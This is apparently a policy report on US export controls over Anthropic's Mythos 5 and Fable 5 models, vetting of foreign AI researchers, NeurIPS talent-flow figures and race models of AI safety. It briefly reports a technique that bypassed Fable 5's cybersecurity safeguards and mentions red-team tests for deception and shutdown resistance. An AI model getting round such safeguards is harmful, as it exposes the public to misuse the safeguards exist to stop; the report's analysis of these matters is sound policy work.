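A letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 went much further than the deemed export rule. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the restriction applied to people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

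Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop users from using its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked the abilities in only one instance and would work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

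The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that a particular activity needs a licence, and it has often done this for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. The letter treated British and Chinese engineers alike, whereas an ordinary deemed export rule would treat them differently.

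The directive's legal basis was also contestable, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the directive, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the rule about military-intelligence users could justify excluding a Canadian customer. The department had also said, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

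A second letter, on 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners and for Anthropic's foreign staff, who had gone two weeks without it. The letter did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, ending an eighteen-day restriction on Fable 5.

The government acted because of a reported flaw in a safeguard, but its directive stopped foreign staff from using the affected model to investigate that flaw. If any of the engineers who knew the safeguard best were foreign, Anthropic had to repair it without letting them use the model. However, shutting off a model does protect the public from its misuse during the repair. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who criticised the directive, speculated that some people worried about existential risk might welcome the delay.

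Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, so it is a weak test of his prediction. The possibility of another one may matter more to people deciding where to build a career. Khawam and Schnabel cite reporting by The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, then backed down after the industry objected.

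### Vetting and security clearances

A week before the letter to Anthropic, the government had taken a different approach. According to Khawam and Schnabel, the president used National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to tell defence, energy and intelligence officials to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models. This help could include personnel vetting, which means checking an employee's background and foreign ties before giving access to sensitive work.

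A company can vet people of any nationality, but a security clearance, the government's formal permission to see classified information, is open only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. If labs required a clearance for access to their models, they would therefore exclude nearly all foreign staff, however trustworthy.

Labs have reason to want government help with vetting, because state law makes some checks hard to do in secret. A Californian employer that hires an outside investigator to look into an employee must tell the employee, get written permission and let the employee ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send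 the lab only a recommendation about access.

That would solve the employer's problem, but a researcher who loses access because of a secret recommendation has little chance of correcting an error in it. The exception to written notice in China's Order No. 841 has the same weakness. Safety could also suffer, because staff who fear an unexplained loss of access may be less willing to complain about a rushed test, especially if their visa depends on the job. A right of appeal to someone outside the lab who could see the evidence would reduce that fear.

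Some politicians prefer to exclude people by citizenship. In January 2026 a group of US senators called for Chinese citizens to be barred from the Energy Department's national laboratories. Congress had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the government grants a waiver. A bar at all the national laboratories would extend exclusion by citizenship to those that do mostly open science.

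The Pentagon has used a similar argument against a private lab. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required the military to stop using the company's models and prohibited defence contractors from using them on government contracts. In a court declaration that month, the Pentagon cited Anthropic's foreign workforce, including Chinese nationals, as a security concern. But Kahn recounts that the dispute had begun over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The company had sought exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Other American labs recruit from much the same international pool, so foreign staff alone cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

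The courts have reached different results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that a federal court in California held a parallel designation, made under another law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, an argument that would apply equally to a company with only American employees. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

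### Prosecutions for stolen secrets

Criminal law applies after a secret has been stolen. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputing systems to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. While still employed there, he became involved with Chinese technology companies and founded one of his own. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

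In an earlier case, Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, took confidential material before he left to join a Chinese electric-car company. Agents arrested him at San José airport in 2018. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

Both men left documents that prosecutors could use as evidence. Tacit knowledge leaves no such record, so prosecution can deter people from copying files while doing little to stop them from taking know-how elsewhere. The convictions show that access to a lab can be worth abusing, and people who favour excluding Chinese nationals rely heavily on such cases. But they don't show how common theft is, because they include only people whom investigators caught and could charge.

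### Exclusion or graded vetting?

The argument for exclusion is that the Chinese state could coerce a person, whatever their loyalties. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. It is debatable how far Beijing could enforce that duty on an unwilling researcher in San Francisco, but the researcher's parents may live where it can put pressure on them. The September travel approvals show that Chinese officials are prepared to restrict people because of what a relative knows, though the approvals are not evidence of espionage.

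Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, recruited foreign aviation engineers by arranging for them to give paid talks in China. The talks gave people who already had the knowledge he wanted an innocent reason to travel, so he did not need a spy with years of training. In 2022, an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology.

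Background checks are poorly suited to predicting coercion because they mainly cover a person's past. A researcher might pass every check honestly, work well for three years, and then get a call threatening a brother's business licence. Someone who believes that a single theft of model weights could do enormous damage may reasonably think that no check is good enough for researchers whose relatives can be threatened in this way.

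Khawam and Schnabel propose that vetting should depend on the harm a person's access could cause. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names searched in government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models, or test for biological or cyber dangers, would face a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest vetting, with continuing checks and questions about money and foreign influence. This follows the government's practice of grading its own posts by the damage their holders could do.

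The proposal has two advantages over a nationality rule. It applies to an American employee with gambling debts as well as to a Chinese one with family in Wuhan. It also avoids driving away people whose access poses little risk, some of whom would otherwise take their skills to Chinese labs. The United States made that mistake in 1955, when it deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen to China.

The effect of graded vetting depends, however, on what reviewers count as a suspicious contact. American rules on military technology, which Khawam and Schnabel use as a model, treat regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their agents or nationals as possible signs of risk. Almost every Chinese researcher who keeps in touch with family at home meets the second criterion. Giving ordinary family ties much weight would in effect turn graded vetting into a nationality ban, but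 giving them no weight would ignore the main route for coercion.

For most jobs, the case for graded vetting is stronger than the case for exclusion, because exclusion is certain to lose talent and the employee often has no opportunity to commit the theft it is meant to prevent. The case for vetting is weaker for the few people who can copy a frontier model's weights. For these people, technical measures may do more than either approach. A system that prevents anyone from copying the weights on their own protects against a coerced employee even if the lab hasn't identified that employee in advance.

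### Weapons data and dangerous-capability tests

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) may force even a lab that prefers graded vetting to exclude Chinese nationals from certain safety tests. The regulations cover military technology and related technical data, and the United States has a policy of refusing ITAR licences for Chinese nationals.

To test whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon, a foreign tester turns off the model's usual safeguards and asks increasingly specific questions. If the model gives a useless answer or repeats public information, there is probably no export. If it produces accurate technical data that ITAR controls, the lab may have exported that data to the tester's country. Neither the lab nor the tester can be sure which will happen until the answer appears. The legal risk is therefore greatest when the model is dangerous,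 which is when the lab most needs a skilled person to examine it.

Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may need to keep Chinese nationals away from work designed to draw out weapons-related information, while still letting them use the models for other purposes. A green card ends the restriction, since permanent residents are not foreign persons. But Chinese applicants can wait years for one, so a researcher may be excluded from this work early in their American career.

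How much testing a lab loses depends on who works there. In a team of ten equally productive specialists, three might be Chinese nationals without green cards. If the lab excludes those three and does not replace them, a test that took seven weeks would take ten. If the release date stays fixed, the remaining seven can do only 70% of the planned work. A lab with a strong safety culture would delay the release or hire more testers, but one under pressure might test less.

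The restriction also affects what researchers know when they move. A Chinese national can spend five years at an American lab learning how to make models more capable, mostly without needing a licence, and never learn how the lab recognises a dangerous answer about nerve agents. If that person later returns to work at a lab in Beijing, that lab gains more skill in building models than in testing them. A rule meant to protect security could therefore reduce the knowledge of safety practice that returning researchers bring with them.

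Part of that loss is justified, because someone who learns to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work also learns something about making the weapon, and limiting the spread of such knowledge is itself a safety measure. Labs can reduce the loss by separating the method from the hazardous material. A Chinese national could design the structure of a test, write the scoring software and practise on harmless chemistry, while colleagues with permission read the sensitive answers. Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown need no weapons data, so a foreign researcher can usually take part in them from start to finish.

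## Counts of where AI researchers work and move

Most counts of AI researchers begin with conference papers, because a paper lists its authors and their employers. The usual source is NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. Some counts suggest that Chinese researchers stay in the United States, while others suggest that they leave or never come. Most of these counts are compatible, because they cover different groups of people.

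### Where the authors of top papers work

The longest-running count is the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a research group at the American think tank the Paulson Institute, began it with the NeurIPS papers of 2019 and repeated it for 2022. After MacroPolo closed, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. In the Tracker, an author's "origin" is the country of their first degree. Their workplace is the country where they work rather than where their employer has its headquarters (MacroPolo, 2020), so a Google engineer in Zurich counts as working in Switzerland.

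| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in US | Work in China | Chinese-origin authors who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 59% | 11% | 37% |
| 2022, as first published | 47% | 18% | 42% | 28% | – |
| 2022, as restated in 2026 | 46% | – | 46% | 27% | 57% |
| 2025 | 57% | 13% | 34% | 41% | 69% |

The 2019 figures and the original 2022 workplace shares come from Sheehan and Zhuang. The original 2022 figures for first degrees come from The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent* and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Comparing the original 42% for 2022 with 34% for 2025 gives an American fall of eight points, while the restated series gives twelve. Leaving out authors with unknown employers would raise both countries' shares, so it cannot by itself explain why the American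 figure for 2022 rose in the restatement and the Chinese one fell. The safest comparison of 2022 with 2025 uses only the restated figures.

The number of researchers working in the United States can grow even as the country's share falls. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, about four times as many. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number working in the United States more than doubled (4.1 × 34/59 ≈ 2.4), and the number in China grew about fifteenfold.

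This growth also changes what "top" means. MacroPolo treated the 2022 authors as roughly the best fifth of AI researchers, and found that the United States was still far ahead as a workplace for the best 2%. In a wider count, the data company Digital Science found 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article by Ma. China therefore leads by more than three to one among all active researchers, but by only about six to five among NeurIPS authors.

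Even that smaller lead is less certain than the large sample suggests. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors, or 40%. They used career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission platform (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Researchers who complete their profiles may differ from those who don't. If 40% of the untraced authors worked in the United States and 35% in China, the two countries would be almost level overall, at about 38% and 37%.

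The Economist made its own count and found that 51% of the 2025 authors had started in China, compared with 57% in the Carnegie sample. Both figures are well above the 29% in 2019, so the rise is well supported even though the exact shares are not.

### Few leave, but a smaller share arrive

To find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving America, Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the Tracker's 2019 sample of 675 authors, which included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had moved elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs.

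If the same proportion left each year, the annual retention rate was the sixth root of 0.87, or about 0.977, which is a loss of 2.3% a year. Counting only moves to China, the loss was about 1.7% a year. Because the sample was only 100 people, the 95% interval for the total loss is wide, from about 1.3% to 3.9% a year. The calculation also compares only two dates, so it cannot show whether departures sped up towards the end, and someone who left for Beijing in 2021 and came back in 2024 would count as having stayed.

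Six years may also be too short to catch many returns. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which follows 10,969 researchers by the year of their doctorate, suggests that people who go back often do so seven to ten years after graduating. A student who published in 2019 and graduated in 2021 would not reach the seven-year mark until 2028.

The low departure rate is also compatible with a sharp drop in the share of Chinese graduates who come to America. If American institutions employ 1,000 researchers of Chinese origin and lose 2.3% of them each year, the group grows with 100 newcomers a year and shrinks with ten. The Tracker reflects this change because each edition starts with a fresh set of authors, many of them young. The share of Chinese-origin authors who worked in China rose from 37% in 2019 to 69% in 2025.

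Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that, as a problem for the United States, the shrinking supply of students "may ultimately be larger than the departures." This seems right for the labs' future supply of skilled researchers. For safety norms, though, a student who never leaves China differs from a researcher who returns after ten years at an American lab, because the student has no American workplace habits to bring home and has never had the chance to influence an American lab.

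Chinese-origin authors working outside China fell slightly as a share of all authors, from about 20% in 2022 (43% of 46%) to 18% in 2025 (31% of 57%). The share of America's AI researchers who had a Chinese first degree still rose by four percentage points, because the American workforce shrank faster as a share of the total. Some coverage, such as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), makes the trend look reversed by reporting this as a rise in the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States.

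The follow-up and the Tracker also lag behind changes in policy. IANS notes that many of the 2025 authors decided to study or work in America years before the recent visa restrictions. The Tracker therefore cannot yet show the effect of the $100,000 H-1B fee, so citing it as proof that the fee did no harm is premature.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio means

The Carnegie Endowment's 30-to-1 ratio compares Chinese-origin AI researchers who work in the United States with American-origin ones who work in China. In October 2026 a New York Times article, which The Straits Times reprinted, stated that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one person in China had "made the opposite journey". Readers could easily take this to mean that 30 people move to America for each one who goes back to China, which the ratio does not measure.

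Because origin here means the country of a researcher's first degree, the ratio leaves out most of the returnees who matter in this contest. Yang Zhilin took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The ratio doesn't count him because he is of Chinese origin and works in China. It would count a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan and now works in Shanghai as an American-origin researcher.

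It is also a count of people at one time, not of moves during a year, and so is Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025. About 3,500 people in the sample worked in the United States and about 1,350 had earned their first degree there, a difference close to the published gain. The researchers who had moved there arrived over many years.

The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but its fall since then is weak evidence that Americans are starting to move to China, because the number of American-origin researchers in China is small in both years. About 1,800 Chinese-origin authors in the 2025 sample worked outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, the ratio would imply only about 60 American-origin authors in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so a few people more or fewer could have changed its ratio a great deal.

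### Headhunters and famous names

The Financial Times reported in April 2026 on headhunters who had moved more than 30 US-based researchers to China in a year. That figure is consistent with the low rate of departure in the Carnegie follow-up, although stories about individual moves make departures sound more common.

About 8,800 of the 2025 NeurIPS authors work in the United States, if the authors whom Ma and Yang could not trace resemble the rest. Around 40% of them, or about 3,500 people, probably have a first degree from China. If 1.7% of that group left for China each year, that would be about 60 people. The headhunters' recruits need not be NeurIPS authors, so this is only a comparison of scale. Still, a recruiter could do excellent business with 30 moves in a year while about 98% of the Chinese-origin researchers in America stayed.

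Lists of prominent scientists who moved don't give the total they were drawn from. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel laureate and the creator of a plant identification app, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. A few researchers might still matter because of the positions they take. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at some of China's top universities. A founder can decide how a lab tests its models, which most of the 87 who stayed probably cannot do, but headcounts weight them all equally.

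Researchers at Stanford used the publications of 1.2 million scholars to count yearly returns to China across all the sciences. They counted an ethnically Chinese scientist as a returnee when the person's affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Times Higher Education. This is good evidence that returns have become more common in science generally, but it does not give the rate for AI or the share of Chinese scientists abroad who went home. Part of the rise probably reflects the growing number who had gone abroad.

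Personal impressions vary even more. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA, a business news outlet, that about 70% of the AI researchers around the student stayed in America and 30% went back to China. The student was describing younger people at one university, whereas the Carnegie follow-up covers people who had already published at NeurIPS by 2019, so both could be right.

### DeepSeek's staff

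Career histories show how far DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, depends on people with experience abroad. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, examined the 356 researchers credited on seven DeepSeek papers. Of the 271 whose career histories could be found, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions.

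If all of the other 85 authors had spent time abroad, the share with purely Chinese careers would be 41%, and if none had, it would be 65%. Either way, a large part of DeepSeek's staff cannot have learned safety habits by working in an American lab, though they could have learned some from papers or from colleagues who had been abroad.

Those colleagues may be concentrated in the core of the team. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, Johnston and Zegart count only ten with purely Chinese careers. Eighty of the 356 authors had held an American affiliation at some point, and they were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

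The same paper reports that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and warns that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The figure only weakly supports the warning. The sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them were always likely to be in China. A Chinese researcher who went to Stanford and then joined Google would not appear in it. To estimate how many people return, one has to start with people who went abroad, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

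Johnston and Zegart also found that time spent in the United States did not predict who went back. Only 13 people had spent five years or more there, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The question matters for safety norms because people who stay longer have more time to absorb an employer's habits.

### Figures that writers misquote

People often quote the Tracker's numbers without saying which researchers they cover. 虎嗅网's *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how readers concluded from two charts that China had overtaken America in AI as a whole, though neither chart measures that. One chart showed where the first authors of NeurIPS papers worked. The other showed that 47% of top researchers had a first degree from China, though many of them worked in the United States.

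In the 2022 Tracker, 38% of researchers at American institutions had a Chinese first degree and 37% had an American one. The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reports this correctly, but it also attributes to The New York Times the claim that most of the world's AI talent graduated from American undergraduate programmes. The Times had put that share at about 18%.

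A website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker* now reports that 38% of all top researchers studied in China, and that 72% of those people work in the United States and only 11% in China. These numbers contradict the Carnegie series, in which 69% work in China, and they probably do not come from the original team. MacroPolo said in a closing notice, found on a copy of its *Regional Dives*, that it would publish no new work on its archived site. The newer material is at the same web address and is labelled "Version 3.0", the name Carnegie China uses for its own edition.

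The website also contradicts itself. Its home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47% where the tracker page gives 38%. The website reports finding 4,622 researchers by identifying every author at three conferences, which together accepted about 9,000 papers. But NeurIPS alone had more than 25,000 authors in 2025. Some of the website's numbers also match older Tracker figures that measured something else. For example, it gives 11% as the share of Chinese graduates who stayed in China, but in the 2019 figures 11% was the share of all authors who worked there. These problems make the website's figures unreliable for judging whether China keeps its researchers.

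### What conference papers leave out

The country of a first degree is a rough stand-in for nationality. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the Tracker's method would class her as American-origin. Someone who took a first degree at Tsinghua in 1995 and has been an American citizen for twenty years would count as Chinese-origin. The Tracker is therefore of limited use in debates about law, because visa fees, deemed export rules and security clearances depend on citizenship or residence, which a list of degrees does not show.

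Conference authors also differ from the staff of frontier labs in where they studied. An analysis by The Economist, cited by 凤凰网, found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. By comparison, 38% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2022 had a Chinese first degree. But when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named came from China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). The share at one lab, or among its most publicised hires, is therefore a poor guide to the share at other labs.

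An engineer who joins a frontier lab and stops publishing disappears from the next NeurIPS sample, even without leaving the country. Google ranked first among the Tracker's institutions in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua University took the top two places in 2025. Google may have fallen behind, or its researchers may have published less of their work. If American labs have become more secretive than Chinese universities, the Tracker's rankings overstate America's decline. This problem affects the Carnegie follow-up less because Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each person worked, whether or not they still published.

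Figures for smaller countries can change a lot from one edition to the next. MacroPolo calculated that Singapore lost 65% of its top researchers between 2019 and 2022, but two of Singapore's universities entered the Tracker's top 20 in 2025. Singapore may have recovered that fast, though MacroPolo warned that its regional samples were small.

The country where researchers work is also an imperfect guide to the safety policy they work under. Outside universities, most of the leading AI researchers in Europe work for American companies, according to MacroPolo. A researcher who moves from Google DeepMind in London to Google in California changes country but may keep the same safety policy. A move between two companies in San Francisco can bring a bigger change in safety rules, but the Tracker does not count it as a move between countries.

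### Adding safety practice to the counts

None of these datasets records whether a researcher has tested a model for dangerous abilities, or whether an employer changed its tests after hiring that person. Adding this would take three kinds of information. The first is what each researcher worked on, which one could partly reconstruct from papers and the contributor lists that labs publish with new models. The second is the month of each move, since a six-year interval cannot show whether a policy changed before or after a hire. The third is a dated record of each lab's practice, including which tests it ran, how long they took and whether the results delayed a release. Published policies cover only part of that record, so labs would have to share internal documents with outsiders.

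Even a complete record might contain too few relevant moves. At about 60 departures a year from America to China, a six-year record would include about 360 people. If one in twenty had worked on safety, that would leave 18, spread across universities and companies that differ in many other ways. Researchers could detect a very large effect in such a group, but probably not a modest one. Including moves within each country would give them many more cases, but it would mix moves that a government influenced with ordinary job changes.

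The dataset could also harm the people in it. A public register of researchers' skills would help Chinese officials choose whose travel to restrict, and would be just as useful to a headhunter or a foreign intelligence service. Publishing only group results would reduce the danger, but with 18 people at a few well-known labs, colleagues could often identify individuals.

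## Models of how a move could change safety practice

Few moves have been recorded, so most claims about how a move affects safety rest on theory. Game theorists treat caution as something that slows a lab down in a race, so a move matters because it changes who is ahead. Sociologists treat caution as something people learn from their profession and take with them when they move. The economist Albert Hirschman, in his work on exit and voice, examined what happens to an organisation when its critics leave.

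### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so adding safety slows a team down by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk because only the winner deploys its AI.

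A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety equals the capability gap between the top two teams divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, and enmity is e. The runner-up can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by undercutting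 it. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the gap narrows to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes more safety risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts back on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, which adds more risk when capabilities are spread this widely. Knowing only one's own capability can be riskier than public knowledge when enmity is low and capability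 matters little, but total ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

### What a researcher changes by moving

A researcher's move would most obviously change the capability of the labs involved. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI "given their talent, money, and other resources" if it took no precautions. A researcher who leaves the leader for the runner-up might lower the leader's capability by 0.05 and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. This would narrow the gap from 0.3 to 0.2 and raise the risk from 40% to 60%. The leader may well lose less than the runner-up gains, since it keeps its code and the researcher's former colleagues. Li and colleagues, in their work on moves between firms, cite direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which a company gains know-how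 by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers. If the runner-up gained 0.05 and the leader lost nothing, the risk would be 50%.

A move in the other direction widens the gap and lowers the risk, to 20% if each lab's capability changes by 0.05. Supporters of open recruitment could therefore argue, though they seldom do, that concentrating talent in the leading lab lets it be more cautious. But the risk depends on the gap between the two best teams, wherever they are. If both are in San Francisco, a visa policy that sends gifted recruits to the second-best lab makes the race more dangerous, even though it increases America's lead over China.

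A move can also change enmity. A lab that has just lost its best people to a hostile offer, or a state that has prosecuted a returning engineer, may mind a rival's victory more. In the example with a gap of 0.3, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the winner's safety from 0.6 to 0.5. Friendships between former colleagues could have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations and merging projects, and people who have worked on both sides would presumably help with either.

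Researchers sometimes leave to start a lab, which adds a team to the race. When two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, adding a third raises the modelled chance of disaster from about 42% to 53%. But the effect of a new lab on safety can't depend only on the number of teams. According to Fletcher and Khan, Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI, maintained a safety research programme and also intensified the competition.

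A researcher who changes labs also knows roughly how far the old lab has got. The model does not cover the case where only one team learns about the other's progress, which is what a job change usually produces.

These calculations leave out the researcher's own attitude to safety. They assume that every team is equally averse to disaster and chooses its precautions strategically, as a single agent, so a careful researcher and a reckless one have the same effect if they are equally productive. Safety expertise matters only if it reduces the speed a team loses by taking precautions. If, after moving, the researcher develops and publishes a testing method that lets both labs achieve the same safety with half the loss of speed, the score becomes c − s/2 and the winner's safety becomes 2Δ/e. The gap of 0.2 that gave a 60% chance of disaster now gives 20%. On these numbers, the published method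 more than makes up for the narrower gap.

### When the better team may lose

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If one state's capability minus its safety exceeds its rival's by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is a parameter called decisiveness and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When d is 0.1, that probability is 52% if m is 1 and more than 99% if m is 50.

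Risk usually increases with decisiveness, because states are more tempted to cut corners when a small lead can decide the race. Decisiveness also determines whether making capabilities public increases risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close may drop precautions to get ahead, and this second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In one example with high enmity, public information becomes riskier than private information once decisiveness, m, exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

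A researcher who changes labs could therefore make the new lab calmer or more reckless, depending on what they reveal about the old one. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. If a well-placed Soviet engineer had defected in 1958 and told the truth, the race might have slowed. An engineer who reports that a rival is three weeks behind will probably speed a race up.

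Nobody has measured how decisive the race between AI labs is. The authors suggest that decisiveness is high when a technology builds on an existing one, and low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works. It would then be high for a lab scaling up a known method and low for a lab looking for a new paradigm, so it may differ between two projects at the same lab.

The paper's other extension matters more for safety norms. In the base model, a careful researcher who joins the losing team adds to overall safety only by slowing that team down. But several labs now release powerful models, and a disaster could come from any of them. Suppose the winner's precautions count for three quarters of overall safety and the loser's for one quarter. If the winner's safety stays at 0.6 while a newcomer persuades the loser to go from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 47.5% to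 42.5%. But the winner's safety might not stay at 0.6. In the paper's model, races are more dangerous when the loser's precautions count for more, because each team is slowed by all of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

Whether close races are more dangerous depends on how hostile the racers are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that lags behind holds off from using a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise that team's work as finding that a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A state far behind a bitter enemy has little to lose from taking the risk. Anyone who thinks the United States and China are bitter enemies should hesitate before using the 2013 model to argue for keeping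 China as far behind as possible.

### Norms that people take with them

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become similar partly because of outside rules and partly because they imitate whoever seems successful when nobody knows what works. They also pointed to the professions, where people who trained in the same departments and read the same journals bring the same idea of competent work to every employer. Managers who hire from that pool end up with similar organisations without planning to.

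If the profession expected every competent machine learning engineer to test models for dangerous abilities, a lab would acquire the habit through ordinary recruitment. It would not matter much whether recruits came from Pittsburgh or Beijing, since both read the same papers. But a profession that teaches its students to beat benchmarks and publish quickly will spread those habits just as efficiently. AI researchers also have no licence to lose, and the risk of losing one helps give doctors' norms their force.

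Beckert (2010) argues that sociologists have paid too much attention to convergence, and that the mechanisms DiMaggio and Powell identified can also make organisations less alike. Among AI labs, this could happen if one lab gained a reputation for caution. Cautious graduates would apply there and the other labs would hire from those left, so the labs would diverge even though their recruits had the same training.

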